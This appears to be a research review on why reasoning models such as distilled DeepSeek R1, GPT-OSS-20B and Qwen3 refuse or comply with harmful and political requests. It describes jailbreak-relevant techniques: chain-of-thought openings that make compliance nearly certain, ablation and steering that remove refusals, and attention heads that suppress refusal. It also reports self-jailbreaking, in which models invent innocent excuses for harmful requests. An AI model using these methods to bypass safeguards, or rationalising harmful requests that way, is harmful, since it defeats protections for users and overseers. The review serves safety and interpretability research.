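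| Opening | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.58 |

All five sentences restate the request in similar words, yet the model almost always refused after some and almost always complied after others. The paper gives results for 28 openings across six requests. On the Llama model, 12 openings led to mean scores of 0.11 or less, and 9 led to mean scores of 0.81 or more.

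The differences in wording look small but may matter. Nine of the 28 openings mention that somebody is asking for the information, and all nine scored 0.07 or less on the Llama model. DeepSeek's training samples may have contained such openings mainly before refusals, but nobody outside the company can check this without the samples.

The pattern carried over well to the Qwen model. The 12 openings that produced refusals in the Llama model scored no higher than 0.33 there, and the nine that produced compliance scored at least 0.88. The seven in between all drew more compliance from the Qwen model than from the Llama model. The two models started from different models but learned from the same samples, so the samples are the most likely source of the shared pattern. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the transfer in only one direction and did not test the openings on R1 itself.

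This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, except that the words that determine whether the model refuses come at the start of its reasoning. The finding applies to a selected group of prompts, which the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. The model's decision may be harder to change on requests it always refuses.

Adding words at the start of the chain of thought can also make these models more likely to refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed one safety-related word there. Attack success on StrongReject requests then fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Longer phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better. With a safety phrase at the start, however, the Llama model's error rate on XSTest, a benchmark that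 includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

### GPT-OSS-20B decides more gradually

For GPT-OSS-20B, the spread of outcomes shrank gradually over the whole chain of thought. Its reasoning therefore seems to contribute more to the decision, which is what OpenAI's training method aims for. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate how deliberation looks without using it to decide.

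The comparison cannot establish that, because GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the distilled model and comes from another company, and the two models' prompts probably differed in kind as well. The researchers selected prompts separately for each model, and GPT-OSS-20B reliably refuses most clearly harmful requests. The published examples for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a request for a post arguing against surrogacy, while those for the distilled model include fraud and deliberate disinformation. Any model may take longer to decide on a borderline request. Running both models on the same prompts would help, if there are enough prompts that each model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

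Other evidence shows that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning affects its decision. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave the model reasoning that argued for either refusing or complying. Reasoning for refusal made it refuse all seven harmless requests. Reasoning for compliance made it comply with six out of ten harmful requests that it normally refused, and with five out of ten in a repeat. With ten requests, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. The experiment also doesn't show when the model would have decided without the supplied reasoning.

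### Removing a refusal direction from a reasoning model

Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations ended most refusals with little other effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the same directional ablation to their four reasoning models. For each model, they computed one direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the chain of thought, then tested both on 487 held-out prompts. Each range in the table spans the results for the two directions.

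| Model | Refused before | Refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% to 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% to 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% to 7.0% |

The method looks weaker on prompts the models firmly refuse. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, the mean score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. Some chains of thought never reached an answer because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish. With one direction, this happened in 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts.

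Ablation also damaged other abilities. Scores on three demanding reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, with two exceptions. Arditi and colleagues had found much smaller losses in chat models. Different benchmarks may explain some of that gap. An early error in a long chain of thought can make the later steps wrong, and one of the three benchmarks, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 problems.

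Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models. The damage to other abilities supports this better than the compliance figures do, because the two papers used different prompts and judges, and Arditi and colleagues' results varied widely across models and settings. In the reasoning models, the directions from the prompt and the chain of thought also had low cosine similarity, which suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction.

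A reasoning model's refusal can also depend partly on the text it has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B toward compliance on 100 requests it had refused. Fewer than half of the refusals turned into compliance when the original chain of thought was left in place, but nearly all did when the model wrote a new chain under steering. With the new chain, about half of that effect remained after the steering stopped. An edit to the activations therefore has to counteract any written reasons for refusing, which an ordinary chat model does not have.

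### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the decision in the activations themselves. They trained a probe to predict from the last layer's activation h whether a model would refuse:

refusal score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, half of them harmful prompts that the model had refused and half harmless prompts that it had answered. Every activation came from the last token before the final answer. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

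Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought. In models that do badly on safety tests, the refusal score for harmful prompts rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same family. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed marker that closes the chain of thought. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff.

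The drop was larger in deeper layers. Models with better safety training, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama distillations of R1, cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that is suppressed at the last moment, but the way they trained the probe makes this uncertain. All the refused prompts were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe could have learned to detect harm, the coming refusal, or a mixture of the two. They also trained it only on the last token, so its readings in the middle of the reasoning are extrapolations.

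The low score at the end is easier to interpret because the probe was trained at that position. There, the probe scores harmful prompts low, like harmless prompts that the model answered. A probe that detected only the harm in the prompt would score the harmful ones higher, unless the harm signal had faded.

### Attention heads that suppress refusal

The marker that closes the chain of thought is the same text every time, so the drop has to come from what attention heads carry over from earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues measured each head's contribution at the cliff by passing only that head's output, Δh, through the probe:

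contribution = w·Δh + b

Most heads had little effect, but a few, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

The researchers then switched off the attention heads with the strongest negative contributions. Disabling about 3% of all heads, or about 31 of the 1,024 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, brought attack success below 10%. Without the edit, attack success was 32.0% on JailbreakBench and 19.0% on WildJailbreak for that model, and 31.2% and 38.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

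The fall in attack success is more convincing than the rise in the refusal score, which was close to guaranteed because the probe that calculates the score also selected the heads to disable. But the fall in attack success should still be checked against the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of disabling heads and propose further training as the practical remedy.

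Here a small edit brought refusals back in models that had received little safety training of their own, whereas researchers studying chat models usually find that a small edit stops refusals. These models evidently had some capacity to refuse that did not show in their normal behavior.

### Repair with 700 training examples

If a model already detects harm and fails only at the last step, a little well-chosen training might be enough to repair it. Yin and colleagues gave each candidate training example a misalignment score:

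misalignment = (refusal score on the plateau) − (refusal score at the end)

An example that scores 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.1 at the end has a difference of 0.8. The researchers selected the 700 examples with the largest differences from a safety training set of about 40,000 and fine-tuned the two distilled models on them. For comparison, they also trained on the full set, on examples chosen by a keyword rule, and on examples chosen by another language model. Each cell in the table gives attack success for Llama-8B first and Qwen-7B second.

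| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% |
| Language model as judge | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in the abstract and 1.3% in the introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, because 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75% and the results list a reduction of 98.3%. The introduction also reports attack success below 5%, but only one of the four results with 700 examples is that low.

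The set of 700 examples worked slightly less well than the full set, but it lowered the two models' scores less on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The scores fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points with the full set, and by 1.0 and 0.7 points with the smaller one.

The experiment did not include a random selection of 700 examples for comparison, so it is hard to say whether choosing examples by the size of the cliff finds unusually useful ones or whether almost any 700 would have worked. Other research on small amounts of safety data makes the second possibility plausible.

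### How harmless reasoning training weakens refusals

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked why reasoning models become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training that contains nothing harmful. They compared reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including some distilled from R1, with the models they were built from. On 313 StrongReject requests, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the original models and between 60% and 95% of the time against the reasoning models.

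The exact rates depend on strict judging. Yong and Bach rated answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe) and set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2. *First Token Matters* reports lower rates, 37% and 49%, for two R1 distillations on the same benchmark. Strict judging cannot explain the whole increase, though, because the original models stayed below 5% under Yong and Bach's standard.

The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests, and labeled 95% to 99% of the StrongReject prompts unsafe when asked to classify them as safe or unsafe. But in their chains of thought, they often made up an innocent explanation for the request, such as that the user must be a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests, so something else must account for the rest.

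Yong and Bach examined how s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science and puzzle problems with worked reasoning, comes to excuse harmful requests. The training data contained none of the phrases the model typically used to do this. They computed one direction in the model's activations for compliance and another for the perceived harmfulness of a request. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's activations already pointed strongly toward compliance, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pointed strongly away from it.

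The reasoning then added to this effect. In 102 cases they had checked by hand, Yong and Bach measured how far a self-jailbreaking sentence shifted the activations along each direction. They also had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer offered an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
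| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse therefore caused the shift, not just the addition of another sentence. When the researchers steered the model toward perceiving more harm right after an excuse, it refused more often again. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models become safer when testers prevent them from thinking, since a model that writes no chain of thought cannot produce an excuse for complying.

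In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that strengthening a model's reasoning can make it less aligned, and they traced part of the effect to particular attention heads.

Yong and Bach prevented the problem in s1.1-7B with very little safety data. They started again from the original Qwen model and trained it on the same 1,000 problems plus as few as 50 randomly chosen examples of reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. Random selection worked here with far fewer than 700 examples, but the model, data and order of training all differed from those in the cliff experiment.

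About 37% of the new model's safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained at least one excuse, but the model refused. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would therefore underestimate how safe it had become.

### Settled at the start or lost at the end

The results on first sentences and on the refusal cliff both cover DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so a difference in models cannot explain their apparent disagreement. However, the studies used different prompts and measurements. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts with mixed outcomes and looked at what the models went on to write. Yin and colleagues used harmful prompts from standard benchmarks and applied a probe to the models' activations.

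The two measurements are compatible. An opening sentence could make compliance nearly certain while the activations still represent the request as harmful. The model has to start its answer at the closing marker, so the probe could detect the outcome only there, even if the first sentence had already fixed it.

The explanations partly conflict. If a model is almost certain to comply after its first sentence, it makes little sense to describe the next several hundred tokens as an intention to refuse. The plateau would then mostly reflect the model detecting harm.

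*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for that reading from six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Weng and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They also measured how much each component raised the probability of refusal words relative to compliant ones, and how much more it did so for harmful prompts. The probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning. The push toward refusal words was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer.

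The jump partly results from the measure, which looks only at the next word. In the middle of a chain of thought, the next word rarely begins a refusal, even if the model is certain to refuse later. So the result confirms that a model can register harm for a long time without starting to refuse, but it cannot rule out an earlier decision stored in some other form.

Weng and colleagues also compared 18 base models with their finished versions. Post-training mainly taught these models to respond to harm that they could already detect. It did not systematically make harm more detectable, but it strengthened the MLPs' push toward refusal for harmful prompts in all 18 pairs.

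*First Token Matters* gives a third account of where refusal fails. It took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and compared those models with R1 distillations from the same families. The paired models had partly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token the signal stayed strong in the chat models and fell in the distilled ones. The gap widened much more for the Llama-8B distillation than for the Qwen-7B one. The Llama distillation's signal also fell on harmless prompts, so the drop is not specific to harmful prompts.

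None of the distilled models was derived from the chat model it is paired with, so DeepSeek's training may not have destroyed an existing refusal signal. The result still poses a problem for the cliff account, because on the same distilled models, one measure of refusal falls at the first token of the reasoning while another stays high until the last token. At least one of these measures must be tracking something other than the decision to refuse.

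The start of the reasoning may not always determine whether the model refuses, however. Answers from the two R1 distillations still varied when the whole chain of thought was fixed, with average standard deviations of 0.108 and 0.118. For some prompts, then, the reasoning did not fully determine the outcome, and the closing tokens could still affect it. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation was only 0.003, so the closing tokens could have had almost no effect on its answers.

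Researchers could separate the explanations by running the cliff probe on pairs of chains that answer the same prompt but start with different sentences, one that reliably leads to refusal and one that reliably leads to compliance. If the score stays equally high in both chains until the closing marker, the plateau reflects harm detection. If the score is already low after the compliance opening, the model loses its refusal at the start, and the cliff comes from other prompts.

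## Why distilled R1 models skip their reasoning on political questions

The distilled R1 models usually write a chain of thought before they refuse or comply with a harmful request. On political questions, they mostly close the chain of thought without writing anything in it and go straight to a refusal or a statement of the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans named this pattern "thought suppression".

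DeepSeek also documents the pattern, though not in connection with politics. In *Update README.md*, the developer msr2000 added a note that R1-series models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", which can hurt their performance. The note recommends making the model start every reply with reasoning.

### Skipped reasoning in three distilled models

Cyberey and Evans tested three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models. They used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Each model answered each prompt once, at the default sampling settings. The researchers searched the final answers for typical refusal phrases and separately counted empty chains of thought.

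| Distilled model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | Harmless | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | Sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-7B | Harmless | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-7B | Sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
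| Qwen-32B | Harmless | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-32B | Sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, these percentages correspond to 634 refusals of sensitive prompts, 605 of them with an empty chain of thought:

605 / 634 ≈ 95%

The share is 97% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 99% for the smallest one. By contrast, when the largest model refused harmful prompts, only 13 of its 132 refusals (10%) came with an empty chain. It wrote some reasoning before the rest. In one published example, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about why someone might want a graphic torture scene and referred to its guidelines before declining.

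The largest model skipped its reasoning on 1,088 sensitive prompts, and 483 of its answers to those prompts (44%) contained no refusal phrase. Many such answers repeat the Chinese government's position. When asked how to propose direct elections in China, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the existing electoral system. Cyberey and Evans did not count how many of the answers were slanted.

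The subject seems to affect which kind of answer follows the empty chain. Refusals were most common for Falun Gong (100% of prompts), the Cultural Revolution (95%) and the Tiananmen protests (90%), and also common for Xi Jinping's wealth (85%). Answers without a refusal were most common for territorial questions, such as Taiwan's sovereignty (95%) and Tibetan independence (90%). These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 prompts per subject.

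The sensitive prompts are also not a representative sample of questions about China. One of the two collections consists of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, and the other was built from subjects that Chinese models seemed likely to censor. The rates therefore describe how the models handle provocative questions. The choice of provocative questions does not explain the contrast with harmful prompts, because those were provocative too.

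### Why another test found almost no skipping

Naseh and colleagues ran the same three models, along with DeepSeek's other three distilled models, on their 10,030 political prompts. For each model, at most 0.07% of the results were censored answers with an empty chain of thought. The difference in prompts could explain part of this gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from about 75% to nearly zero, because the full R1 censored its answers to all 10,030 prompts.

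Whether a distilled model skips its reasoning may depend on how the software starts each reply. Cyberey and Evans let the model produce the first token of its chain of thought, so it could close the chain immediately. If the software supplies that token, as DeepSeek advises, the model has already started reasoning and can hardly skip it. Naseh and colleagues don't report how they started their distilled models' replies, but in most of the few censored answers they found, the model wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before refusing. We would expect this if their software supplied the first token.

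If this explanation is right, it could also partly explain why their results conflict with the refused topics that Rager and colleagues found in the 70-billion-parameter model. Two people who download the same model could then see very different amounts of censorship because of a small difference in formatting. Running the same prompts in both formats would be an easy way to settle the question.

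### A direction for thought suppression

Cyberey and Evans also looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it reasons. They did this only for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Right after the marker that opens the chain of thought, the model's next token is usually one of two that differ only in the number of line breaks. One leads into ordinary reasoning and the other leads to the marker that closes the chain. For each prompt x, the researchers calculated

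suppression(x) = p(closing token | x) − p(reasoning token | x)

If the closing token has a probability of 0.9 and the reasoning token 0.1, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to reason. The researchers computed a direction from these scores with the same weighted method as for refusal.

The new score is easier to measure reliably than the refusal score because it requires only the probabilities of two tokens, not sampled answers. The activations' components along the new direction also correlated more closely with this score than those along the refusal direction did with the refusal score.

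The researchers used 1,800 prompts to compute candidate directions, 1,000 to choose among them and about 2,200 others to test the direction they chose. In the test, sensitive prompts had the highest average component along the direction, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Steering away from suppression made the reasoning token more likely, and steering toward it made the closing token more likely. When the researchers set the component to its neutral value, the two tokens were about equally likely.

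This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the model starts to reason. It is weaker evidence of a mechanism specific to censorship, because the researchers built the direction from the probabilities of the same two tokens. A similar method could probably find a direction for many other choices between two common tokens. Connecting the direction to censorship requires examining the answers that follow.

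For political questions, Cyberey and Evans give examples of steering but no success rate. Without steering, the model refused to say what happened in China on June 4, 1989. With steering, it reasoned and described pro-democracy demonstrations, a violent government response and deaths. It also explained why the subject is taboo in China, which it had refused to do without steering.

The examples also show that restoring the reasoning does not guarantee an accurate or uncensored answer:

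- The steered answer about June 4 gives that date as the start of the protests, which had begun in April. It mentions tear gas and rubber bullets but not the live ammunition that killed people.
- When asked for arguments for Taiwan's independence, the model under moderate steering reasoned at length but still treated Taiwan as Chinese territory since ancient times. Under stronger steering it argued for independence, but its reasoning falsely claimed that Taiwan gained international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. That was the year the People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations.
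- When asked for coded ways to mock Xi Jinping, the model reasoned about the request and refused anyway. Only stronger steering produced an answer, and much of it was advice to avoid direct criticism.

A researcher who checked only whether the model started to reason would count all of these as successes. Measuring how often steering restores a useful answer would require testing many prompts and fact-checking each answer.

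### Does skipping the reasoning cause the refusal?

Skipped reasoning and refusal could occur together without one causing the other, since a political topic might trigger both. Rager and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They first measured how well an empty chain of thought predicts a refusal, using a balanced set of 300 responses. They found that 96% of the refusals had an empty chain (recall) and that 60% of the responses with an empty chain were refusals (precision).

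If the set contained 150 refusals and 150 other responses, the number of non-refusals with an empty chain follows from these figures:

refusals with an empty chain = 0.96 × 150 = 144

all responses with an empty chain = 144 / 0.60 = 240

other responses with an empty chain = 240 − 144 = 96

The model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the responses that were not refusals. These included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the Communist Party's official positions. Skipped reasoning is therefore a poor sign of refusal by itself, but when the model does reason, it is a fairly good sign that the model will answer.

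Rager and colleagues then forced an empty chain of thought on 100 everyday questions that the model normally answers. It refused only three, one of them about types of tea and their origins. This result is compatible with a true refusal rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Skipping the reasoning can occasionally cause a refusal, but it usually doesn't make the model refuse ordinary questions.

They also report that an empty chain pushes the model toward refusal even when it still answers. To measure this, they compared the model's scores for two possible first words of the answer, "Sorry" and "Okay". These scores, called logits, are the numbers a model converts into probabilities. If D is the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Okay", their measure is

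S = D(with an empty chain) / D(with normal reasoning)

They found S = 3.43 ± 1.21 and took any value above 1 as evidence of a stronger tendency to refuse. That holds only if D is positive with normal reasoning. The ratio of the two words' probabilities is e^D, so the same value of S can mean opposite things:

| D with normal reasoning | D with an empty chain | "Sorry" relative to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|
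| +1 | +3.43 | Rises from 2.7 to 31 times as likely |
| −1 | −3.43 | Falls from 0.37 to 0.03 times as likely |

Rager and colleagues do not report the sign of D. A negative D would not be surprising, since the model normally answers all 100 questions, though neither word is a typical way to begin an answer about photosynthesis. The ratio also becomes unstable when D is close to zero. Reporting the two differences separately would avoid both problems. Until they are reported that way, the three refusals are better evidence than the ratio.

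The opposite experiment, in which Naseh and colleagues made the full R1 start its chain of thought on 10,030 prompts it normally censors, had a much larger effect. R1 reasoned and gave an uncensored answer on 97.86% of them. Of the other 215, it plainly refused 13, and on 202 it reasoned but still gave a refusal or a canned answer. The 97.86% figure measures how often R1 avoided recognizable censorship, not how accurate its answers were, and it doesn't apply to the distilled models.

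These two experiments are compatible, because they changed the reasoning on different kinds of questions. On an ordinary question, the model has a normal answer to give with or without reasoning. On a political question, the answer it gives without reasoning is usually a censored one. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model fit this account:

| Prompts | Refused after reasoning | Refused with reasoning skipped |
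|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 of 492 (2%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Harmful | 119 of 498 (24%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Sensitive | 29 of 367 (8%) | 605 of 1,088 (56%) |

These counts, calculated from the percentages that Cyberey and Evans report, are observational. Nobody controlled when the model skipped its reasoning, so the two columns cover different prompts. The model may have reasoned mainly about the milder political questions, which it would have been less likely to refuse anyway. Forcing an empty chain on political questions that the model normally reasons about would show how much of the difference in refusals comes from skipping the reasoning.

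### Where the empty chains came from

Thought suppression in the distilled models most likely comes from DeepSeek's fine-tuning samples, some of which had no chain of thought. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek started from did not put their reasoning in a separate block, so they had no block to leave empty. They learned that format from DeepSeek's samples.

Part of the training data described in *DeepSeek-R1* came from DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that answers without a chain of thought, and this part may have included political questions. If DeepSeek reused approved answers to those questions without adding reasoning, the distilled models would have learned to give such answers after an empty chain of thought. But refusals of harmful requests usually come with reasoning, so DeepSeek may have added a chain of thought to those samples.

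The wording of the answers supports this. The full R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refuse political questions with the same two sentences, and their statements about Taiwan share many phrases. Rager and colleagues interpret thought suppression as a sign that the model memorized state-approved responses. But when asked about health workers who opposed China's zero-COVID policy, the 32-billion-parameter model praised the sacrifices of frontline health workers, so it had apparently learned a style of answer that it could adapt to new questions.

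The form of the request matters as well as its subject. Naseh and colleagues gave the full R1 English translations of 1,965 articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet, asked it to summarize or translate them, and found no censorship. If the political subject alone triggered the canned answers, these tasks should have triggered them too. The result makes more sense if R1 learned the behavior from examples of direct questions, although the model also has less need to produce its own account when the text is in the prompt.

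Brevity cannot explain most of the thought suppression on political questions. The models may have learned that short replies need no reasoning, which probably explains some of the empty chains before harmless answers. But refusals of harmful requests are just as short as political refusals, and the 32-billion-parameter model did some reasoning before 90% of them. Many of the state-aligned answers are also full paragraphs.

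The direction that Cyberey and Evans found suggests that the model has learned an internal signal that determines whether it reasons. This is compatible with the explanation based on training samples, because fine-tuning on political questions with empty chains could lead the model to develop such a signal, which would then apply to questions outside the training data. It is unclear whether the signal represents politics in particular or any question for which the model has a ready answer. Harmful prompts also had higher components along the direction than harmless ones, even though the model rarely skipped its reasoning on them.

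Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment shows that a few training examples with empty reasoning chains can be enough to teach a model this kind of censorship, but not that DeepSeek used such examples or left out the reasoning to censor.

### Censorship that survives the reasoning

An empty chain of thought is a convenient sign of censorship, but a test that relies on it will miss some cases. Naseh and colleagues defined both of their main types of censored answer in R1 as having no reasoning, so neither type covers answers in which R1 reasons its way to the official position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such answers about Taiwan. R1's chains of thought contained the claim that the island had always belonged to China and a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately.

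*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that R1 passed none of ten Chinese-language tests about Taiwan, while the older DeepSeek Chat passed five. The paper suggests that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship. A split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if the models were equally likely to pass, so the difference may well be real, but ten questions on one subject are weak evidence about reasoning in general. The two models were also trained differently, and the political samples in R1's training could explain the result equally well.

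Other reasoning models can also refuse after thinking a question through. Naseh and colleagues ran their prompts on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals, most about Tiananmen. In the example they published, the model's reasoning covered the protests, the declaration of martial law, the killings and China's censorship of the subject. The model then declined to summarize the subject.

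## How a political topic is turned into a censored answer

A model must recognize that a question is political before it can censor the answer. Frank divides the process into three stages: detecting the topic, routing it to a kind of response (a refusal, a slanted reply or an ordinary answer), and generating the text. If these stages are separate, cutting the link between detection and response should end the censorship and leave the model's factual knowledge intact.

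Frank treats the three stages as a way to organize the results and acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce them. Most of the evidence comes from editing a model's activations and checking what it then writes.

### The same topic can lead to different responses

A model can detect a political topic without censoring it. Frank's probes classified prompts on unseen topics equally well in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, at 97.9% for each model's best layer. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also distinguishes political prompts from neutral ones, yet it refused none of the political prompts in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi's training never connected the topic to a refusal. These rates cover only refusals, so they don't rule out slanted answers.

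A single model can also respond differently to different political topics. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B eight prompts on each of 15 Chinese political topics and had three language models classify the answers by majority vote. The table shows six of the topics.

| Subject | Refused | Evasive | Government framing | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
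| Falun Gong | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Tibet | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Xinjiang | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| South China Sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Qwen3-8B refused 9 of the 120 prompts, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen. Human checks found that about 97% of the refusal labels for this model were correct, but nobody checked the finer categories this way.

The strength of the political signal doesn't determine the response either. In a set of 17 prompts, one that only implied a political meaning scored 8.19 on a scale of political content inside the model, and Qwen3-8B answered it factually. The model refused an openly political prompt that scored lower, at 7.76. If it refused every prompt above some threshold, it would have refused the first one too.

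### Wrong events in Qwen3-8B

In the earlier of the two papers, Frank removed the political direction from four models. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but hardly ever gave a correct answer. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticize the Communist Party. The table compares this edit with removing a safety direction, which was computed from harmful and harmless prompts. The answers come from runs at several strengths.

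| Answer | Political direction removed (96 answers) | Safety direction removed (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Vague filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled text | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

The paper reports that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or date, but the rows for those two errors add up to 59%. The total reaches 72% only if it includes the vague filler. By either count, the edit failed to recover accurate answers.

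Frank infers that Qwen3-8B's political direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing the direction damages that knowledge. The facts are probably present in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that censored models, including Qwen3 models, sometimes correctly answer questions on forbidden topics.

The way Frank made the edit suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the refusals may have stopped because the model no longer represented the question's topic correctly, and not because its tendency to refuse was gone. The original direction for this model came from comparing prompts about Tiananmen alone with neutral prompts. A control question in the later paper, for example, is about the Berlin Wall in 1989. The difference between two such groups includes whatever marks a prompt as politically sensitive, but also whatever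 distinguishes Tiananmen from other historical events. The edit also reversed the activation's component along this direction instead of just removing it. If a Tiananmen prompt has a component of 9 and the neutral prompts average 3, a reversal to −9 puts it 12 below the neutral average. An edit this large could push the model toward a different event.

Frank later tried a different edit on Qwen3-8B, subtracting a fixed multiple of the political direction at one layer. As the multiple grew, refusals of the eight Tiananmen prompts fell from 100% to zero, and the judges labeled the replies first evasive and then factual. These labels don't establish that the replies were more accurate than the Pearl Harbor answers, because the judges had no category for a confident account of the wrong event and may have labeled it factual. They could choose only among refusal, evasion, government framing, harmful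 guidance, incoherence and factual.

Adding the direction made Qwen3-8B refuse neutral questions about other countries, up to six out of eight in some categories, but the model never refused the ones paired with Hong Kong questions. The political signal can therefore trigger refusals, although how easily it does so depends on the subject.

### Did the other three models answer accurately?

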